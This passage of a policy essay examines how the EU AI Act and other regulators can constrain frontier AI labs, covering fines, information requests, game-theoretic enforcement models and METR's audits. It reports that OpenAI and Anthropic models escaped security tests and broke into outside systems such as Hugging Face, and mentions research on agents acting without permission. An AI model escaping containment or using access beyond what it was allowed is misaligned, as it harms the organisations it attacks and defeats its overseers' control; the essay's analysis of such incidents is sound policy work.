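Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, and AI that acts outside human control among these risks. The provider also has to notify the Commission that it has such a model, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* states. It does not need a licence to train or release one. The Act therefore works more like workplace safety law than the law on new medicines, because the company goes ahead and the regulator steps in if it finds a breach or a danger.

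The duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, published in July 2025, that spells out how a company can meet them. Signing is voluntary, but under the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign can expect more questions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, but Meta had not when Christoph wrote in May 2026.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, so two models from the same lab can be under different obligations.

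### From an information request to a fine

The European Commission usually begins a case by requesting information. *Article 91* lets it demand the documents that a provider has to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. Each request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can ask for source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and its access can match or exceed that of the lab's employees. It can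 require the lab to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators looked at. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. That would count against Accenture, which Anthropic pays to supply embedded evaluators.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask a lab to comply with the basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the clause on compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54, which set the basic duties and require foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, but not to Article 55. The Commission can ask a lab to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawing a model has no such condition, so the text seems to make the most drastic measure easier to justify than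 a milder one, though a court might well read the clauses together. A lab can also offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding before it closes the matter.

When the danger is urgent, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if it sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence points at first sight to a breach.

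Formal proceedings can lead to a fine. The Commission sends the lab its preliminary findings, and the lab gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each new step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

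### What the maximum fine would cost

*Article 101* of the AI Act caps the fine at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. The cap is the same whether a company breaks a rule, withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure. In each case, the Commission has to show intent or negligence.

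Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, above €9 billion. Alphabet reported 2025 revenue of just over $400 billion, 3% of which is about $12 billion. It spent about $91 billion that year on capital investment, mostly servers and data centres, so the largest possible fine would equal about seven weeks of that spending. Shareholders would notice, but the fine would not stop the company from training models.

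The fine is weaker against a lab that spends far more than it makes in sales. Anthropic's recent computing deals are worth an estimated $517 billion at most. For a fine to reach even 1% of that, Anthropic would need annual sales of more than $170 billion. The deals cover several years, so the fine would be larger relative to a single year's spending. But the maximum is also based on the previous year's sales, so if a lab's sales triple within a year, it can be fined at most 1% of its current sales. Money from investors doesn't count as turnover, so the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised on the stock market doesn't increase the maximum.

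Exclusion from the EU market is a bigger threat to a company like this than a fine. The lab would lose its current European sales, which grow as it does, and its customers there would go to competitors. A rich lab can budget for a fine, but one that has promised investors rapid growth would struggle to explain losing the European market.

### The first case

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from security tests and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

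Both labs told the Commission before they told the public, according to Reuters. They did so days before the Commission could compel labs to cooperate. Until then, it had relied on their goodwill. Earlier in the year, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Anthropic was less forthcoming about Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the company declined to discuss the model's risks with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began.

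When the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, it was adding 38 people to the AI Office and had opened a channel for whistleblowers (Fortune, 2026). It also reserved the right to interview the labs' employees. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Some requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and others went to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Many of the companies were therefore answering questions about copyright, which have little to do with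 the power of frontier labs.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, adds that the AI Office had already reviewed documents the labs volunteered and found them insufficient. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they affected European companies, and how the labs had changed their risk assessments since. It sent each lab two requests and received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek, a French technology site.

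On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies, and as of 5 December it had not announced any proceedings.

This is a modest but real use of power. The Commission decided that what two labs had chosen to tell it was not enough, and demanded more under threat of a fine. It was also slow, waiting until late November for answers about events the labs had made public in July, although it lacked the power to demand answers for the first few days of that period.

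### Whether the Act reaches a model under test

The labs have a possible defence, because Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Another clause exempts models built and used solely for scientific research. Both clauses are meant to protect the freedom of science and avoid hampering research, according to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Some lawyers conclude that an accident during a test falls outside the Act.

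A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico gave the press a different reading. The official agreed that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, which the official believed had happened with Hugging Face. It is sensible to end a testing exemption when the model leaves the test environment, but the exclusion doesn't mention escapes. It depends on whether the model was already on the market or in service, and the exception for real-world testing seems meant for deliberate trials. The Commission will have a stronger case if the model was already on sale when the lab tested it.

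Bloomberg's sources also argued that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The violation would then be the lab's poor preparation, and the break-in would only be evidence of it. Virkkunen has said that the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If a court agrees, a lab that sells a model in Europe would also have to answer for how it handled the model before selling it.

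The same uncertainty affects models that a lab uses for its own work and never releases. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the question open but argues that the Act covers most of them. His argument goes as follows:

1. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU.
2. When a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the Act treats the model as if it were on the market.
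3. A lab that wants useful work from a model nearly always builds it into a system, with software tools and permission to act.
4. The model is then subject to the Act, even if no customer ever sees it.

On this reading, the exemption for science is narrow, because scientific research has to be the model's only purpose. Pistillo separates science from product development by borrowing from the EU's law on chemicals, which treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study deception would be exempt, but one that makes the lab's training of commercial models more efficient would not. He admits the analogy has limits, because pure science can be done on an enormous scale, as with the particle collider at CERN, and a discovery that starts as science can end up in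 the next product.

A lab could answer with a recital that Pistillo also cites. Under this recital, a provider's duties should not apply to a model it uses for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes a similar distinction. A court could spend years deciding whether an unreleased model that writes most of a lab's code is "essential" to the lab's products.

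The Act also has a geographic limit, because each of Pistillo's routes requires some link to the EU, such as European staff who use the model or its output. A lab could avoid all of these routes by confining an unreleased model to its offices in California. This gap matters more than the outcome of the two current cases because labs increasingly use unreleased models to build their successors. That practice was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting a slowdown.

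### Pressure from Washington

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. Bloomberg expects formal probes could add to the tension. A recent precedent began in December 2025, when the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country.

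A single authority is easier to pressure in this way. The Commission also negotiates trade for the whole EU, so Washington can link a case against a lab to a tariff on cars. If the Commission gives way, no national authority has the power to take over its supervision of general-purpose models. But a small country acting alone would have less bargaining power and be more vulnerable to retaliation. The EU can threaten tariffs of its own, and it still fined X.

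### How the Act does on the tests of broken power

Three of the four tests set out earlier can already be applied to the Act. The fourth, whether a limit still holds if the lab moves or an authority backs down, depends on more than one regulator.

| Test | What the law permits | What had happened by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider can stop a release or a training run | The Commission can keep a model off the EU market or have it withdrawn. It has no express power to halt training | It had not announced a restriction on any model |
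| Outsiders can get information without the lab's consent | The Commission can demand documents and access, including to model weights | More than 30 companies had received requests, and both labs had replied. The Commission had not announced an evaluation |
| Someone other than the lab writes the rules | Parliament and the member states passed the Act, and independent experts drafted the code | The duties had applied for 16 months |

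The Act partly passes the first test. The Commission can stop a release in Europe, but the lab can still sell the model elsewhere and train the next one. According to Pistillo, the code of practice comes closer to a limit on training, because its signatories promise to continue development only if the systemic risks are acceptable. But the code is voluntary, and the lab is the first to judge whether the risks are acceptable.

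The Act is strongest on the second test. The Commission's evaluators, unlike embedded ones, would not need the lab's invitation. A lab could still refuse and pay the fine, and a company with enough to hide might find that worthwhile. The Commission would then have to decide whether to ban the model. The Commission also needs evaluators who know what to look for. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, four times as many as the AI Office had working on safety before the summer.

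The Act passes the third test more clearly than any arrangement in the United States described so far. The labs took part in consultations on the code and may have influenced it, but they could not veto the law. They keep some discretion, because each signatory to the code is expected to write its own safety framework and define the levels of risk it will accept.

Four months is too short to judge a regulator by its fines. The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. The fine on X came 28 months after the duties began. At that pace, the first fine under the AI Act would come around the end of 2028. Christoph also thinks the early cases changed the platforms' behaviour well before any penalty, because companies saw that the Commission was serious.

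A fine in 2028 may come too late. Frontier labs release new models every few months, so the fine would punish conduct involving models that few people still used. The Commission can avoid this delay by ordering interim measures before a case has formally begun. But it would have to take a popular American product away from European customers on preliminary evidence, and defend that decision in court and to the US government.

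## Models of one global enforcer against many local ones

People who favour many regulators expect several small enforcers to hold up better than one big one like the Commission. Ostrom argued in prose for action at several levels. *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) makes the case with a mathematical model of climate agreements, in which either one global body or many local ones punish free riders.

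### The collective-risk game

Players in small groups each start with some money, which they can pay into a common pot or keep. If enough members pay, the group averts a disaster and everyone keeps what they have left, including those who paid nothing. If too few pay, the whole group may lose everything. Each player would therefore like the others to pay enough without her.

In the model, defectors pay nothing, cooperators only contribute, and punishers contribute and pay a tax to support a body that fines defectors. The body works only if enough players pay the tax.

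In symbols, each player starts with b, a contribution costs c, the tax is t and the fine is f. If a group misses its target, its members lose their remaining money with probability r, which stands for the risk as the players perceive it. A player's average result is then:

- for a defector, b if the group reaches its target and (1 − r)b if it doesn't, minus f wherever a body imposes fines;
- for a cooperator, the same as for an unfined defector, minus c;
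- for a punisher, the same as for a cooperator, minus t.

Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco used 100 players in groups of four and required three of the four to contribute. They set b at 1, c at 0.1, t at 0.03 and f at 0.3. When the perceived risk is 0.2, the results are:

| Player | Group reaches its target | Group misses its target |
|---|---|---|
| Defector, not fined | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Defector, fined | 0.70 | 0.50 |
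| Cooperator | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Punisher | 0.87 | 0.67 |

From time to time, a player compares her average result with another player's and, if the other's is better, probably copies that player's strategy. About 1% of the time she picks a strategy at random instead. The players don't plan ahead. Biologists developed this approach, evolutionary game theory, to study how behaviour spreads in a population. The model gives the share of groups that reach their target over the long run.

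### Why the global enforcer collapses

Either kind of body needs the support of a quarter of the players it covers. A local body therefore needs one punisher in its group of four. The global body needs 25 punishers among the 100 players, and then it fines every defector. The share of groups that reach their target depends heavily on the perceived risk:

| Perceived risk | One global body | Local bodies |
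|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 97.6% |

At the lower risk, the global body loses its support after it succeeds. Random changes of strategy occasionally produce 25 punishers, the fines begin, and defectors start to copy the players who contribute. Soon almost everyone contributes and the body has almost nobody left to fine. Cooperators then do slightly better than punishers because they don't pay the tax, so punishers gradually become cooperators. Once fewer than 25 punishers remain, fines end for all 100 players at once and defection returns.

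Local bodies are subject to the same free riding, but they don't all fail together. Suppose only 15 of the 100 players are punishers, too few for a global body. A defector still has about a 39% chance of meeting at least one of them among her three partners, which makes her average fine about 0.12. That is more than the 0.1 she saves by not contributing, so defecting leaves her worse off. If a few punishers drop out, only some groups lose their enforcer.

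The calculation proves that, under these rules, voluntary support can sustain local enforcement where it can't sustain a global body. But the result owes a lot to the requirement that a quarter of the players volunteer, which means one volunteer for a local body and 25 at once for the global one. Few real regulators depend on support like this. The EU, for example, pays for the AI Office out of its budget, whether or not the labs think it is still useful. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* that other models of the same dilemma assume a central institution that exists from the start and always works. One such model appears in *Central governance based on monitoring and reporting solves the collective-risk social dilemma* (2018), whose title states its conclusion.

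### Why high risk removes the difference

When the perceived risk is 0.5, most groups succeed with no enforcer at all. The payoffs explain why. Without fines, a contribution helps the player who makes it only if exactly two of her three partners also contribute, because hers is then the decisive third. If a share p of all players contribute, the probability of this is

3p²(1 − p)

which is never more than 4/9, or about 44%. A decisive contribution saves her r × b on average and costs c, so contributing pays only if the probability of being decisive is greater than c/(rb). At a risk of 0.2 that threshold is 50%, which is out of reach. At a risk of 0.5 it is 20%, and contributing pays whenever between about 31% and 92% of players contribute. Players who copy success then settle near 92%, where about 97% of groups reach their target. An enforcer has little left to add.

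Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco thought the perceived risk from climate change was low, so they took the first row of results as the relevant one. It isn't obvious which row applies to AI. The heads of the leading labs say publicly that the danger is serious. If they believe it, and if this game describes their situation, they should be able to hold back without an enforcer. They say they can't, which suggests either that they privately think the risk is lower or that this game is the wrong model of their situation.

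### Rewards and elections

Sun and colleagues kept the same settings but replaced the fines with rewards for players who contribute. At a risk of 0.2, local bodies that only punish again achieved 56.6%, and those that only reward achieved 99.87%. Local bodies did better than the global one at every level of risk. But the rewards are unrealistically large for the tax that funds them. One supporter who pays a tax of 0.03 triggers a reward of 0.3 for every contributor in the group, up to 1.2 in total. When Sun and colleagues tied the size of the incentive to what supporters had paid, rewards still did better than fines, but the improvement was smaller.

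Garrido, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance*, let each group choose between fines and rewards. Players who pay the tax vote, the majority decides, and a tie splits the money between the two uses. The model compares designs by the perceived risk at which about half of all groups succeed, so a lower number is better:

| Local institution | Risk needed for about 50% success |
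|---|---|
| None | 0.755 |
| Punishes only | 0.695 |
| Rewards only | 0.675 |
| Elected | 0.640 |

Elections help because either punishers or rewarders can then spread and lead a population out of defection. In simulations with a risk of 0.8, rewarders did this about five times as often as punishers.

The 2013 result is also fragile. In the earlier model, local punishment was enough for more than half of groups at a risk of 0.2. In the newer model, it needs a risk of almost 0.7, although the required shares of contributors and punishers are the same. Among other changes, groups have eight members instead of four, and the fines depend on the tax. Two punishers fund a total penalty of 0.12, so two defectors lose 0.06 each, less than the 0.1 they save. Garrido and colleagues studied only local institutions and relied on the 2013 paper for the claim that global ones do worse, so their model adds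 no new evidence against a global enforcer.

### Overlapping coalitions without punishment

A later model, in *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues, 2019), has no fines. Players can cooperate inside a coalition, join one and contribute nothing to its work, or stay outside. Part of what a coalition produces goes only to its members, and the rest benefits everybody. The players don't know the rules of the game, but they see how well others are doing and copy those who do better.

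With one coalition for everyone, cooperation always collapses. All members receive the same benefit, but only the cooperators have contributed to it, so a defector always looks more successful. The proof holds for a benefit of any size, even if each contributor would get back several times what she put in, because she never sees what happens when contributions are lower.

Several overlapping coalitions give her something to compare. Those with more cooperators produce more, and players can see that their members are better off. Let R be the benefit from one more unit of contribution and q the fraction of that benefit that returns to the contributor. Cooperation among members grows when

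Rq − 1 − K > 0

where K is the cost of ignorance. With a single coalition K equals Rq, which leaves −1. With many small overlapping coalitions K is close to zero, so cooperation spreads if Rq is greater than 1.

In the 2019 model, overlap also helps for a reason unrelated to sanctions, because players learn from the differences between coalitions. But if Rq is less than 1, the contributor gets back less than she puts in, and cooperation declines no matter how many coalitions there are. Overlap can help players learn that a contribution already serves their own interest. It doesn't make a selfish player give something up for the benefit of others, which is what critics of the labs want a regulator to do. Rq may well be above 1 for a hospital that rejects a faulty diagnostic tool, but probably not for a lab that gives up its lead for the world's safety.

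Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues also leave out two things that matter a great deal for AI. Their players can't go forum shopping by choosing the institution whose rules suit them best. All players also carry equal weight, so none can force the others to cooperate or wreck the arrangement by refusing. The paper leaves open whether many coalitions still do better when the largest player free rides in all of them. It also assumes that members behave the same way in every coalition and that all coalitions face the same problem. It doesn't recommend splitting up an inclusive arrangement that already works, so it gives no reason to divide the AI Office's powers among 27 governments.

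### Whether frontier labs fit the model

The 2013 model depends on having many equal players. If the players are the four biggest labs, they form a single group, so a local body for that group is also the global one. The local advantage lasts over a wide range of group sizes, but according to the model's supplement it should disappear as groups approach the size of the population, because the local system then becomes a global one. If the players are countries, there are enough of them to form many groups, but the United States and China carry far more weight than the rest.

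*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) applied a similar evolutionary model to AI ethics guidelines and recommended smaller groups in which cooperation requires little sacrifice and the perceived risk of failure is high. Holding back a frontier model requires a substantial sacrifice, so labs are harder to organize this way. Small groups are easier to find among the users of AI. Hospitals in a region or insurers in a national market, for example, could support a body that monitors them.

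The assumption about harm transfers worst to frontier AI. In the collective-risk game, each group averts or suffers its own disaster, and even the "global" enforcer only fines defectors in many separate groups. A success rate of 56.6% is a great improvement on 0.05% if the failing groups harm only themselves. But if one failure anywhere harmed everyone, and the 100 players formed 25 groups that succeeded or failed independently, a 56.6% success rate would give less than a one-in-a-million chance that all 25 succeed. At the higher risk, the local bodies' 97.6% success rate would give a 54% chance, compared with 30% for the global body's 95.3%. Local enforcement still does better, but both chances are too low if a single model could cause a catastrophe.

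Players in the game also copy one another freely and start again with fresh money after a disaster. Labs can copy a rival's published safety policy, but they can't easily see what the rival does internally or what its precautions cost. They also can't learn from a disaster that nobody survives.

### When unsafe work pays in every round

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI development differs fundamentally from the climate problem and needs its own models. In climate models, people hesitate to pay for something everyone needs. In AI development, the winner may take most of the gains, and developers bear more of the risk individually.

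One such model, by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, treats AI development as a race over many rounds. A developer who skips safety work saves its cost and moves s times as fast, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. In a short race the final prize matters more than anything earned on the way. Two safe developers split the prize. Two unsafe ones also split it, but they reach it sooner, so their average return per round is (1 − p)s times as high. Both are therefore better off safe when

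p > 1 − 1/s

But an unsafe developer who races a safe one takes the whole prize. Imitation therefore favours safety only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway, so regulation helps in this range. Below 33%, developing fast is better in the model, and above 78%, developers choose safety by themselves. With more than two racers, the range that needs regulation widens because a single unsafe developer can win the race. In a short race, these results hold even if the racers share the setback.

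This makes penalties harder to design than in the collective-risk game, where a fine of 0.3 easily outweighed a saving of 0.1. In the race, a developer that the regulator catches loses its income for that round. This is a strong deterrent in a long race, but in a short one the prize is so much larger that the results stay the same even if the developer also loses its income in all later rounds. Han, Pereira and colleagues conclude that a regulator in a short race has to control the speed of development itself. For a lab that expects to win such a race, a fine of 3% of last year's sales would be a minor expense, while a regulator's power to halt training would affect its chance of winning.

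*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple two-player version. In each round, against a safe rival, an unsafe player earns 2.4 and a safe player earns 1.0. Against an unsafe rival, they earn 2.0 and 0.6. Unsafe work therefore earns 1.4 more whatever the rival does. The setback threatens only the winner, so a player who is behind risks little by cutting corners to catch up. People seem to respond to this incentive. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also reacted to their rival's choice in the previous round. The experiment suggests that restraint can spread from one lab to the next but can also break down once one falls behind, though a game for small stakes is weak evidence about companies with billions invested.

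*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of a terrible accident need not stop the race. If a disaster would hurt every competitor equally, whoever caused it, its size cancels out when a competitor compares moving first with letting a rival do so.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get a more hopeful result by letting two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, where 1 is the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and usually more likely as the gap widens. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Let λ measure how dangerous an all-out race is for the firms. There are three cases:

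- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a permanent slowdown;
- if λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping pace with safety are stable;
- if λ is above (1 − g)α, an all-out race is no longer stable, but keeping pace is.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, both firms would prefer to keep pace with safety. But in one example, a leader who slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. Neither firm wants to slow down alone, though neither needs a fine or treaty to do so if it expects the other to slow down too. The heads of the labs describe their own position in a similar way. Even when the danger is high, a leader whose models are already far ahead of safety may prefer to keep racing. The firms also count only their own lost profits, so they may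 race when the danger to everybody else would justify a slowdown, and then somebody has to force them to stop.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new models stay hidden for a time before release. In the middle range of danger, a mutual slowdown then lasts only if the delay is short enough, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. An inspector with access to unreleased models could shorten that delay without making the models public, provided both firms believe its reports.

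## Many independent checks: when overlap works as a backup

Even an honest inspector misses things that a second one might catch, which is one of the main arguments for having many regulators.

### Landau's case for duplication

Twentieth-century reformers of American government usually saw two agencies with the same job as a waste of money. The political scientist Martin Landau defended such duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). After an emergency landing, the pilot told him that something had gone wrong with the rudder but other features of the aircraft had made up for it. Engineers deliberately build spare capacity into airliners, and Landau thought public administration needed it too. He added that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt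 at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a regulator misses a violation with probability 0.4. If three such regulators examine the same conduct independently, the probability that all of them miss it is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

If three independent regulators each miss 40% of violations, together they miss about 6%. A single regulator would have to cut its miss rate from 40% to about 6% to do as well, which may be harder than setting up two more mediocre ones.

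In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a paper for the Brookings Institution think tank, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about AI. They oppose calls by Altman and the UN Secretary-General for a global AI agency like the one for nuclear energy, and prefer a "network of networks" of governments, expert groups and standards bodies. Their model is the internet, where data can take another route if a cable fails. They expect overlapping efforts to work as natural experiments, and some to fail without bringing down the rest. They note that the internet has no central governing body, but admit that engineers had to add much of its security later.

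The comparison is weak where a lab needs only one regulator's approval. A message needs only one open route to reach its destination, and spare routes would likewise help the lab, which could avoid the strict regulators and use the lenient one. Also, many of the forums that Kerry and colleagues list, such as UNESCO and the G7 group of rich democracies, issue principles or voluntary codes. If one fails, another can publish better principles, but neither can stop a lab.

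### Who can stop what

Several kinds of body already constrain AI companies, or would under current proposals. Their powers differ a great deal:

| Body | Lever | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Inspect models and publish findings | No |
| Standards bodies | Define good practice | Only if a law or contract makes the standard binding |
| Competition authorities | Fine companies and order them to change their terms | Yes, if the conduct harms competition |
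| US state attorneys general | Sue under state law and negotiate settlements | Yes, through a court order or a settlement |
| Courts | Award damages and issue injunctions | Yes, once somebody with a valid claim sues |
| Insurers | Raise premiums, exclude risks or refuse cover | Not directly, but customers may avoid a product they can't insure |
| Licensed private auditors (proposed) | Grant or withdraw a certificate that brings legal protection | No, the lab can carry on without the protection |

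Even the bodies that can block an action mostly deal with a narrow subject. In 2025 a federal court in California considered whether Anthropic had infringed authors' copyright by copying their books. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC* (2025), the judge distinguished between books the company had bought and pirated copies. Anthropic then settled for about $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of 500,000 works, according to Tech Brew (2026). The legal maximum of $150,000 per work would have come to $75 billion. The threat of such damages got the authors a large payment, but Anthropic did not have to withdraw any model.

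State attorneys general have come closer to addressing dangerous releases. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure after it accepted conditions, one of which confirmed that a safety committee could halt a release. The committee is OpenAI's own, so the states don't hold that power themselves.

Insurers can shut down an activity without meaning to. Ball (2025) recalls in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that unpredictable lawsuits caused a panic in the American insurance market in the 1980s. Makers of vaccines and aircraft, among others, could not afford insurance or get it at all. Insurers respond to the claims they expect to pay, and a useful vaccine can generate more claims than a dangerous AI model that nobody has used yet.

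Landau's arithmetic applies only when several bodies check the same conduct. A copyright court, a competition authority and an evaluator of AI models' hacking abilities each look for something different, so none is likely to notice what another has missed.

### Italy acts first against Meta

Two authorities examined the same conduct after Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's service for businesses on 15 October 2025. The new terms shut out companies whose main product was an AI assistant and left Meta's own assistant as the only one available. The terms were due to apply to existing assistants from 15 January 2026.

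Italy's competition authority had been investigating Meta since July for giving its AI assistant a prominent place in WhatsApp, and it widened the case on 25 November. The Italian Competition Authority's *Meta AI* (2025) announced on 24 December that Meta had to immediately suspend WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots, because the terms could do serious and irreparable harm to competition before the investigation ended. Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed" and said chatbots strained systems it had not designed for them, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025).

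The European Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December but did not issue an order until 9 June 2026. Meanwhile, Meta had let competitors back onto WhatsApp for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to the ban. The order gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties.

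Italy took 29 days from widening its case to issuing an order, while the Commission took 187 days from opening its investigation. The comparison overstates Italy's speed, because Italy already knew the company's conduct from the earlier case. But the Commission also had little experience with such orders, having issued only one before under rules that took effect in 2004.

The case supports the claim that a smaller authority can act while a bigger one is still preparing. But Italy's order was an incomplete backup because it covered only Italy. Meta exempted Italian phone numbers and kept the ban in most other countries. In the rest of the EU, other companies' assistants had no access for almost seven weeks and then had to pay for it.

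Italy was also able to act only because the Commission allowed it to. When the Commission opens a competition case, national authorities normally lose the right to apply EU competition law to the same conduct. Xinhua's *EU probes Meta over AI access to WhatsApp* (2025) reported that the Commission left Italy out of its investigation. Otherwise, Italy's authority, which had acted faster, would have had to drop its case under EU law. The two authorities also coordinated their work, so the arrangement fits Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren's definition of polycentric governance, but it depended on a central body choosing to share its authority.

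### What METR could not publish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. From mid-August to late October 2026, it studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's best guess was that AI itself was helping, and it was confident that growth in computing power was not the reason for the speedup.

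METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

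An outside check therefore corrected a company's account of itself, as Landau would have hoped. But nobody else can properly check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and list in general terms what it couldn't discuss.

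Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defends them in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The concern is reasonable, since publishing methods for faster AI research would intensify the race. It justifies withholding the evidence from the public, but not from a regulator bound by confidentiality, who could check METR's reading of it.

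Redaction has mattered less in other assessments. METR studied the risk of AI agents acting without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle when the evidence of risk also shows how to build better models.

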